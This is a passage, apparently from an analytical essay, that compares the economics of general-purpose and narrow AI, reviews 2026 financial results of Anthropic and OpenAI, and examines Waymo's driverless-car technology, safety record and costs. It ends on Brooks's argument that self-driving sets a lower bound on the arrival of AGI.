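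The essay also argues from evolution that general intelligence was useful only once, when repeated ice ages favoured animals that could adapt fastest, and that nature otherwise favours narrow intelligence. This may show that a large, flexible brain rarely helps an animal enough to justify the energy needed to grow and maintain it. But a company, unlike an animal, can copy a trained network and spread the cost of training across the copies.

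### Sharing one large cost

When Drexler predicted an economy of specialised AI services in 2019, it was reasonable to imagine training a separate network for each service, because training was still fairly cheap. Doing so becomes very wasteful once a capable network costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The alternative is to train one large network on broad data and then adapt it to each task, either by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on examples of the task) or by writing and testing a suitable prompt.

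A simple calculation shows when the general route is cheaper. Let G be the cost of training the general model once, a the cost of adapting it to one task, and n the cost of building a narrow system for one task from scratch. For N tasks, the general route costs G + aN and the narrow route costs nN. If a is less than n, the general route is cheaper when

N > G / (n − a)

With invented figures of G = $1 billion, n = $20 million and a = $1 million, the break-even point is 1,000 / 19, or about 52.6, so the general route becomes cheaper at 53 tasks.

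| Number of tasks | General route | Narrow route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,001 million | $20 million |
| 10 | $1,010 million | $200 million |
| 52 | $1,052 million | $1,040 million |
| 53 | $1,053 million | $1,060 million |
| 1,000 | $2,000 million | $20,000 million |

The narrow route looks fifty times cheaper than the general one to a company with one job to automate, but it costs about ten times as much for an economy with thousands of jobs to automate. Both comparisons are correct, and much of the disagreement about premise 3 comes from considering only one of them. In 2017, an investor with $20 million could pay for a narrow system but not a general one, and nobody had yet shown that broad training would make adaptation so cheap.

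The break-even point depends heavily on a, the cost of adaptation. If a task needs so much special data and safety testing that adaptation costs $15 million, the break-even point rises to 200 tasks. If adaptation costs as much as starting from scratch, the general model never pays for itself. Driving may be close to that case, because a driverless car needs sensors, road data and safety tests that a model trained on text does not supply.

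Sharing the cost also changes the order in which companies automate tasks. On the narrow route, they automate one task at a time, starting with the most profitable, and the first $1 billion pays for 50 of them. On the general route, companies spend the same $1 billion before automating any task, but each task after that costs only $1 million, so many can follow quickly. The general route also favours a small number of very large developers, since few companies can afford G. A weakness in the original network can then carry over to every product built on it.

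### Cost per use

The calculation so far covers building a system and leaves out running it, where narrow systems have their best chance of winning. Suppose the general model already exists, so that nobody choosing between the two routes has to pay G. Let each use cost g with the general model and s with a narrow one. For a single task, the narrow system is cheaper in total when the number of uses Q satisfies

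Q > (n − a) / (g − s)

With the same n and a, and with invented running costs of 1 cent per use for the general model and a tenth of a cent for the narrow one, the break-even point is about 2.1 billion uses. A service with a billion uses a day would reach it in just over two days. One with 10 million uses a day would take about seven months, and one with 10,000 would take 578 years. Narrow systems should therefore do best in a few enormous, repetitive tasks, leaving the many smaller ones to general models.

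As general models get cheaper, a narrow system needs more uses to break even. If the general model's cost per use drops from 1 cent to a fifth of a cent, the narrow system needs 19 billion uses. Developers of general models have been cutting prices in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's renewed growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

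Companies can also combine the two routes. They can adapt a general model to one task and then compress it, or have it label many examples and train a small network on them. A translation service doesn't need a model that knows how to run a company, so it can discard much of the network and answer more cheaply. The finished product is narrow, but somebody had to pay for a general model first. A market full of small, specialised networks would therefore be weak evidence for the commercial claim if most of them came from general models.

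### The narrow systems that earned money early

Ad ranking, recommendation and fraud detection were profitable uses of machine learning long before ChatGPT. All three base a business decision on a prediction that the company can check against what happens next. An ad ranker estimates the probability p that a person will click an advertisement. If the advertiser pays b for each click, showing the advertisement earns p × b on average. An advertisement with a 2% chance of a click at 50 cents is worth 1 cent, so it ranks above one with a 0.5% chance at $1.50, which is worth 0.75 cents. A recommender makes similar estimates for films or products. A fraud detector estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and the bank weighs the likely loss against the risk of annoying an honest customer.

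Banks were using neural networks to score card payments in the 1990s, and advertising supplied most of Google's revenue throughout the 2010s. These businesses fit the cost formula well because they make the same kind of decision an enormous number of times. They are weaker evidence about deep learning, because many early systems used simpler statistical methods. An ad ranker's share of the profits is also hard to separate from that of the search engine or website that attracts the audience.

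Whether such systems are superhuman depends on how the task is defined. No person could score thousands of payments a second, but a pocket calculator is superhuman in the same sense. If the task is to judge one suspicious payment without time pressure, an investigator who can telephone the cardholder has an obvious advantage over a network that has only the transaction record. The systems are far better than people at making fairly good predictions quickly and in bulk. This makes them valuable, but it is a looser standard than beating the best humans at a recognised skill.

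The systems that clearly meet the strict standard have earned much less money directly. Stockfish is free software, and DeepMind gives away AlphaFold's database of predicted protein structures. A system can therefore be superhuman without being profitable. An ad ranker, by contrast, can make money while being wrong most of the time, because a bad choice of ad costs a fraction of a cent. A driving system that was wrong as often would be useless. The success of early narrow systems was good evidence that narrow prediction is profitable when mistakes do little harm, but poor evidence that a machine that takes over a whole dangerous job would be the next to make money.

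### What the general-purpose developers earn

By 2026 general-purpose models had become a very large business. The table shows results for the second and third quarters of that year. An operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The adjusted margin is a company's own version of that result, which leaves out some costs and is given as a percentage of revenue.

| Company and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
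|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second | $11.6 billion | $974 million profit | 19% |
| Anthropic, third | $17.0 billion | $567 million loss | 15% |
| OpenAI, second | $6.7 billion | not given | −150% |
| OpenAI, third | $10 billion | $13.5 billion loss | −109% |

Anthropic's figures come from its filing for a stock market listing, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) sets out in detail. OpenAI hasn't published such accounts. Its revenue and adjusted margins come from press reports summarised in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and the $13.5 billion loss comes from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The adjusted loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion. The companies' revenues aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic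 includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

Anthropic is close to covering its costs. Over the first nine months of 2026 it had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, roughly 4% of its $33.2 billion revenue. It blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented under short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under long-term ones, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Its net loss over the same nine months was much larger, at $104 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. Most of that is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that can convert into shares, so the net loss is a poor guide to whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them.

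OpenAI is much further from profit. In 2025 it lost $21 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, even on the adjusted measure. Landymore also reports that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for.

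These losses point to a flaw in the simple cost example, which assumed that a developer pays G only once. In practice, competitors release better models, so the developer has to train another. Suppose it replaces the model every year for five years and adapts each new version to every task, while a narrow system lasts the full five years. With the earlier figures, the general route costs 5G + 5aN, and the break-even point rises from 53 tasks to 334. General-purpose developers therefore need to attract and keep many more customers than the first calculation suggested.

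Anthropic has committed itself to costs on that scale. Rijo reports about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases lasting up to two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take about 13 years to earn that much revenue. Investors appear to expect its revenue to grow enough to cover those costs, since they put a record $81.3 billion into its stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But a long slowdown in sales would make the commitments very hard to meet.

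The evidence for the commercial claim is therefore mixed. If ad rankers and fraud detectors count as superhuman, narrow systems became profitable and widely used long before general-purpose ones. If they don't, the claim depends on machines that take over a recognised job. Among those, general-purpose models bring in far more revenue than Waymo's driverless taxis, which still lose money. Anthropic's profitable second quarter is too short a record to show that general-purpose models will stay profitable.

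Premise 3 was also wrong about machines that do only nine tenths of a job. Needing a person beside the machine does remove most of its value in driving, because a driver who may have to take over at any moment saves no working time. It matters much less in writing software, where a model can work on a program for an hour while the programmer does something else, and the programmer can then spend 20 minutes checking and correcting the result. Unreliable general-purpose models can therefore sell well wherever people can check the work afterwards, as they can in much office work.

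The premise was more accurate about buyers. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for the tokens its models process, with a smaller part from subscriptions. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead among corporate customers to its coding tools. Many of those customers are paying for help with one recognisable job, as the argument predicted, but they are getting it from a model that can also do hundreds of others.

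## Driverless cars: how they work, how safe they are and what they earn

People who made the argument favoured driving as an example when hardly anyone could buy a ride in a driverless car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs a large driverless taxi service. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By mid-2026 it was selling more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the industry lobby group NetChoice.

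### From sensors to steering

A driverless car has to detect what is around it, predict what will happen next and choose a path, many times a second. At 30 miles an hour it travels 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second.

Waymo's newest cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Cameras pick up colour and detail, such as the state of a traffic light, but they are poor at measuring distance. A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. Light travels about 300 million metres a second, so a pulse that returns after 400 billionths of a second has covered 120 metres, and the object is 60 metres away. Radar measures speed directly and works better than cameras or lidar in rain and fog.

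The car also has a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. Satellite navigation can be wrong by several metres, enough to put a car in the wrong lane, so the software locates the car much more precisely by matching lidar readings to the map. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo's preparations in Germany begin with mapping streets and testing cars with specialist drivers at the wheel.

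Perception software, mostly neural networks trained on labelled recordings, turns the sensor data into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. Prediction software then gives each object several possible futures and a probability for each. The planner compares candidate paths for the car. In a simplified form, it picks the path τ with the lowest expected cost:

C(τ) = Σₖ pₖ c(τ, k)

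Here pₖ is the probability of the k-th future, and c(τ, k) is the cost of taking path τ if that future happens. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cyclist ahead will swerve into the lane. A collision has a cost of 1,000 points, and waiting behind the cyclist has a cost of 4 points for the delay. Overtaking has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points, so the car waits. It would overtake only if the chance of a swerve fell below 0.4%. Near that threshold, a small error in the prediction can change what the car does.

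Newer planners learn much of this from recorded human driving. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo trained a planner on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation alone worked well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly, but adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures in the hardest situations by more than 38%.

When the software's confidence is low, it can send a query to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and supplies information or suggests a route. Waymo says an independent audit found that its cars are autonomous by industry standards despite this help. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, suggested in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies had largely moved the human driver out of sight rather than removed the need for one. He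 admitted that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

### Levels and operational domains

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. The descriptions of the upper four are based on *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
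|---|---|---|
| 0 | gives warnings or brief help | drives |
| 1 | steers or controls speed | does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | steers and controls speed | watches constantly, ready to take over |
| 3 | drives in specified conditions | sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | drives in specified conditions with no human supervision | nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | drives in all conditions | nothing |

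Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, and no Level 5 car exists. The levels describe who is responsible for the driving and are a poor guide to skill. A shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace without supervision is at Level 4, while a car that crosses a continent is at Level 2 if a driver has to supervise it.

A car's operational domain consists of the places, roads, weather and hours in which it is allowed and able to drive. A company can often make a system safer by shrinking this domain, for instance by keeping cars off the road during storms. A safety record therefore applies only to the domain in which the cars drove.

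### Why the last failures take the longest

Karpathy told Patel that he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014, and thought at the time that the technology was very close. But a good demonstration is weak evidence of how well a product will work. A car that fails on one trip in 50 will give a visitor a perfect ride 98% of the time. At the same failure rate, a service with 500,000 rides a week would fail on 10,000 of them.

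Many of the remaining failures come from the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers about 800,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will therefore meet a given once-in-a-lifetime event about five times a week.

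Karpathy calls the work of removing these failures a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each further nine removes 90% of the remaining failures, and in his experience each takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla added two or three nines in his five years there.

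This is because the remaining failures become rarer and more varied. If engineers want 100 recordings of a situation that occurs once every 10,000 miles, their cars have to drive about a million miles. For one that occurs every 100,000 miles, they need 10 million. A larger fleet and better simulators help keep the effort from growing tenfold each time, and some fixes cover several situations at once. Karpathy's rule is an engineer's rule of thumb, and the next nine may take more work than the last.

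Still, the rule gives a sensible estimate of the timescale. Patel mentioned an average of one human mistake every 400,000 miles. To match that, a prototype that fails every 10 miles has to become 40,000 times as reliable, which is about 4.6 nines. At Tesla's pace, as Karpathy remembered it, that would take roughly 8 to 12 years.

Forecasters in the mid-2010s expected driverless cars to arrive much sooner than they did. In December 2015 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would reach full autonomy in about two years. In 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer expected most Lyft rides to be in autonomous cars within five years. In 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo announced deals in 2018 for up to 82,000 cars, but its fleet in 2026 was roughly 3,000, according to The New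 Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. By then Ford and General Motors had given up their driverless projects after losing a lot of money.

### How many miles are enough

Americans drive so far between fatal crashes that proving a driverless car is safe is a large project. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving it would take, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the calculation treats each mile as a separate trial that either includes a failure or doesn't.

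If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as people, testers need enough miles that a car with the human death rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / p = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

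A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This assumes that nobody dies at all. The same method gives the distance needed when there are some deaths.

| Deaths during testing | Miles needed to show human parity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon who studies driverless safety, told The New Republic that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how fatalities would turn out. That figure is reasonable given the table, since cars with half the human death rate would have about five deaths in a billion miles, just few enough to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers on this measure.

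Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It agrees that this is too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. The national death rate is also a rough comparison for city taxis, because it includes rural roads and freeways. Testers also have to decide whether miles driven by an older version of the software count as evidence about the current one.

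Safety can be tested over far fewer miles using injuries instead of deaths. RAND's report gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. By the same formula, under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show parity with human drivers.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The figures below cover all its driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

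| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes where average human drivers would have been in about 1,020. The comparison includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

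To compare its taxis with human drivers, Waymo starts with the crashes it must report to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. It takes the human figures from police reports in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. Finally, it raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

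Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Dividing the number of crashes in a city by the total miles driven there would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest step to question, because it relies on a national estimate. Without it, the human rate falls to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage falls to 74%. The airbag comparison doesn't use this correction and still shows an 82% reduction.

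Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers, because a taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the crashes of every American operator from 2021 to 2024 and found that about half of the driverless cars involved were empty. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

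By a rough calculation, if all Waymo's crashes were as likely to cause injury as the occupied ones in Jang's data, its injury rate would be about 1.56 times as high, or 1.04 per million miles. Even under this harsh assumption, the rate is 72% below the benchmark, or 59% below it without the correction for unreported crashes.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defended the figures but conceded that an outside analysis would be more credible. IIHS has since published one. Its researchers removed duplicates from the 2021 to 2024 crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

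The results for individual cities agree less well.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |

IIHS had little data for Austin. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is the largest by one method but the smallest of the three well-measured cities by the other. The two studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting for busy neighbourhoods may raise its San Francisco benchmark considerably. The overall result is much more dependable than the result for any single city.

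The reductions also vary by type of crash in the way you'd expect from a machine that doesn't get drunk or look at a phone. By Waymo's count, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, and those that injured pedestrians were 93% below. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below it, and they now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS study, found that people ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of cars driven by people. This counts against some critics' suspicion that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause other drivers to hit them.

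Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, discusses a New York report that found Waymo had fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. He rejects the finding on serious crashes, which is hard to believe given Waymo's numbers. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles, so professional drivers would have to average more than 90 million miles between such crashes to do better. But Waymo says no public data exist for a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

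Waymo's cars are clearly superhuman in the looser sense of being safer than the average driver on city streets in mild climates. But the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or new to driving, and no one has shown that the cars are safer than sober, attentive and experienced drivers. It is still unknown whether they meet the strict standard of being safer than the best drivers.

### Failures that crash statistics miss

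On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymo cars blocked busy intersections. Waymo's explanation, quoted by Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, was that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first, and the sudden rise in requests created a backlog. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

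A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. If 1,000 cars each send one query an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight workers can handle them. If a power cut makes every car send 12 queries an hour and each answer takes a minute, the company needs 200 workers. Human drivers make these decisions themselves, so they don't have to wait for the same office.

Waymo responded by updating the software so that cars would cross dark signals more decisively. Brooks compares the old requests to a debugging feature that engineers would normally make unnecessary before a large launch. The update reduces the risk of another jam but also removes a check, so its effect on safety depends on how often the staff had been correcting the cars.

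Roadworks have caused a more persistent problem. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered a section of Route 101 that was closed for construction. The department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps. Separately, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

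The department called the intrusions "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in the rest of the country too. It had offered them in only five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its taxis could still use city streets, and the company reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

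These incidents are consistent with Waymo's safety figures, which cover only surface streets and count only crashes. A car that drives past a road crew without hitting anyone doesn't raise the injury rate, even if it frightens the crew. But the incidents do show that the first set of fixes failed. Roadworks are hard because cones and workers can replace the mapped lanes overnight, in a different arrangement each time.

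Waymo has also had to recall its software several times, which for a driverless fleet usually means sending every car an update. A December 2025 recall followed reports that Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reported two more, one of which had no fix yet.

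A serious failure can end a company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi followed a normally sensible rule, to pull over after a collision, and rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned under it. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the crash. General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

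### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Tesla and Zoox, Waymo's two main American rivals, have much smaller robotaxi operations. The New Republic counted fewer than 4,000 robotaxis from the three companies combined, in a country with 285 million registered vehicles. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel. Tesla relies on cameras instead of lidar, which makes its cars cheaper and gives it recordings from millions of customers. Karpathy, who helped to build Tesla's approach, considers it more scalable. Brooks thinks that Tesla is not on a path to a real service and that only Waymo and Zoox matter.

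Outsiders can't settle that dispute by comparing crash rates, because Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026). IIHS found 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles between 2021 and 2024, but without the mileage outsiders can't tell whether that is many or few. Most of the evidence that driverless cars are safe is therefore about Waymo.

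The three largest operators in China, Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai, have about 3,000 vehicles between them, according to an analyst's estimate in The New Republic. City governments have set aside pilot zones and built digital infrastructure for these vehicles. Pony.ai began making a profit on its rides across Guangzhou within two weeks of launching its latest vehicle. This is the best sign so far that robotaxis can make money, but a profit on rides in one city may not cover a company's research and overheads.

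### What a ride earns

Alphabet doesn't report Waymo's results separately, but includes them in Other Bets, a division with several unrelated businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, Other Bets had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Anthropic's revenue that quarter was about 45 times that of Other Bets.

Waymo hasn't published a cost per ride, but the division's figures give a rough ceiling on its revenue and loss per ride. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would have given 6.5 million in the quarter. If all the division's revenue came from those rides and all its loss came from Waymo, each ride brought in $57 and lost $315. The true figures are probably lower, since both totals include other businesses. The loss also includes engineers' salaries and preparations for new cities, which Waymo would have to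 pay for even if it gave no rides.

The division's revenue grew only 8% in a year, although Waymo's rides grew much faster. This suggests that changes elsewhere in the division hide much of Waymo's results. Investors can learn very little from these accounts about whether an extra ride makes money.

The costs that outsiders can estimate are encouraging. The New Republic puts the sensor hardware on Waymo's newest vehicles at about $20,000. Waymo's 3,000 cars give 500,000 rides a week, or about 24 rides per car per day. If the sensors last five years at that pace, they add about 46 cents to the cost of a ride.

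People may be more expensive. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether these companies make a profit. Suppose a remote worker costs $30 an hour and each car completes two rides an hour. One worker per car would add $15 to every ride, about as much as a driver at the same wage, while one for every 20 cars would add only 75 cents. Waymo also needs people to clean, charge and rescue its cars. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Each job could use up much of the fare from a short trip.

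Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo's service was not yet economical and that making it so would be a slog. Investors are more optimistic, and put in $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion. Lenders added $5 billion in October. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, so the valuation was $8,400 for each of that year's rides. That makes sense only if the service becomes many times larger and each ride becomes profitable. In some cities, driverless cars already meet the part of the commercial claim about wide use, but they are not yet profitable.

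### How narrow the system still is

Waymo's system does one job, and it fits Goertzel's practical sign of a narrow system fairly well, because its engineers have to map new cities and rework the software for roadworks or power cuts. A human driver who moves from Phoenix to Berlin needs a few days to get used to the signs, but can drive there without anyone mapping the streets first.

The boundary between narrow and general is less clear inside the system. In 2024 Waymo researchers published *EMMA*, which describes a driving model built from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. EMMA takes in camera images and text describing the route and the car's recent movement. It outputs the car's future positions as text, and it can also list nearby objects and describe the road layout. Training one model on all these tasks gave better results than training a separate model for each, so breadth helped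 somewhat even within driving.

EMMA, a research project, could process only a few images at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computation. Waymo has since said that, for its taxis, it trains large models and uses them to teach smaller networks that need less computation and can run in a car. One of the large models builds on Gemini to interpret unusual scenes. A general-purpose model trained on text and pictures may be able to recognise a burning vehicle even if no Waymo car has ever driven past one.

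General models can also give driverless cars practice. In February 2026 Waymo introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. The simulator can produce matching camera and lidar data for events that the fleet has rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can therefore work on the long tail without waiting for rare events to happen. The practice is useful only to the extent that the simulated scenes behave like real ones. For example, simulating only road crews that stand behind neat rows of cones would not have prepared the cars for Route 101.

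The London company Wayve trains one network to handle most of the steps from sensor input to steering, and aims to enter new cities without detailed maps. If that succeeds at Waymo's level of safety, adapting a driving system to each new place could become much cheaper. The same system would then need little local work to drive somewhere new, much as a language model can handle a new task after a change of prompt.

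Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix three years before Google released Gemini, so a purpose-built system was enough to start the business. That supports the original argument that narrow superhuman systems will arrive first. But the service had to expand beyond a few cities with mild weather to reach the enormous market that investors had in mind, and Waymo is now using general-purpose models to help it expand.

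## Whether general intelligence must come after self-driving

Waymo did not need general intelligence to start a driverless taxi service. Rodney Brooks claimed, however, that general intelligence cannot arrive before cars can drive themselves. If he is right, car engineers' estimates of how long self-driving will take are also estimates of the minimum wait for general intelligence.

### The lower bound

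Brooks set out the argument in May 2019, in "AGI Has Been Delayed". It has four steps.

1. A machine with human-level general intelligence could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. AGI therefore cannot arrive before a machine that can drive.
3. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then ran the driverless car company Aurora, put self-driving cars 30 to 50 years away.
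4. AGI is therefore at least that far away, which means 2049 at the earliest.

Brooks was answering much shorter forecasts. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of survey respondents expected it within five to ten years. Brooks argued that a general intelligence can do everything a driving system can and more, so nobody can build one before building a driving system. He did not claim that a car needs general intelligence to drive, and he corrected commenters who thought he had.

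The first two steps imply that T_drive ≤ T_AGI, where T_drive is the date of the first machine that can drive and T_AGI is the date of the first AGI. This is true if "general" includes driving. One commenter doubted that it does, since driving seems closer to a reflex than to reasoning. Brooks replied that a machine unable to do things people can be taught is not as general as a person. That definition is reasonable, but there are others. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of theirs, and Kokotajlo (2023), in *AGI is easier than robotaxis*, defines AGI as a program that could replace any remote worker and outdo the best humans at every important remote task. By either of these definitions, AGI could arrive before a machine that can drive.

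There is also a gap between the second and third steps, even on Brooks's definition. An AGI would itself be one way to get a self-driving car, so

T_drive = min(T_car, T_AGI)

where T_car is the date when car engineers would succeed without AGI. Suppose they need 40 years and AGI is 15 years away. Machines will then be able to drive in 15 years, and the engineers' forecast will turn out to be wrong. Urmson's estimate sets a lower limit on AGI only if he had already ruled out AGI arriving sooner, which is the point in dispute. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay put this practically: a few AGIs could design a robotaxi, software included, and send the plans to a factory.

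### What Urmson forecast

The two dates also have to measure the same thing. AGI arrives when one machine has it, so the matching date for driving is when one machine can drive as a person does. Urmson seems to have meant a later date. In an April 2019 interview, The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, he expected "small-scale deployments in the next five years" and then a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. In a Slate interview that June, quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years and thought it would take 30 to 50 years for them to be everywhere.

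A commenter on Brooks's essay collected similar quotations and concluded that Urmson expected the technology to be ready by 2020 or 2021. Brooks accused the commenter of "mining words". He thought Urmson clearly meant Level 5, and that the early services would run only in limited areas where a car could stop if it couldn't handle a situation. That reading is possible, since cars must be able to drive anywhere before they can be in use everywhere. But Urmson discussed Levels 4 and 5 together, and new car technology normally takes decades to spread once it works, because people keep their old cars for years. Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* also took him to mean that the cars would appear gradually over the whole period.

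Urmson's short-term forecast has held up fairly well. Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020 and had about 3,000 cars in ten cities by February 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis now available in 10 cities* (2026). But in other interviews from 2018 and 2019, Urmson expected tens of thousands of vehicles within a few years. Brooks correctly ruled this out for 2020 and 2021.

### Why cars have taken so long

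A weaker version of the argument relies on probability and needs no strict lower bound. Bouchard (2023) asked in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* how likely it was, in a world that would reach AGI by 2030 or 2035, that no company would have a Level 5 car by 2023. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much depends on the answer:

new odds of AGI by 2035 = old odds × P(no Level 5 car | AGI by 2035) / P(no Level 5 car | no AGI by 2035)

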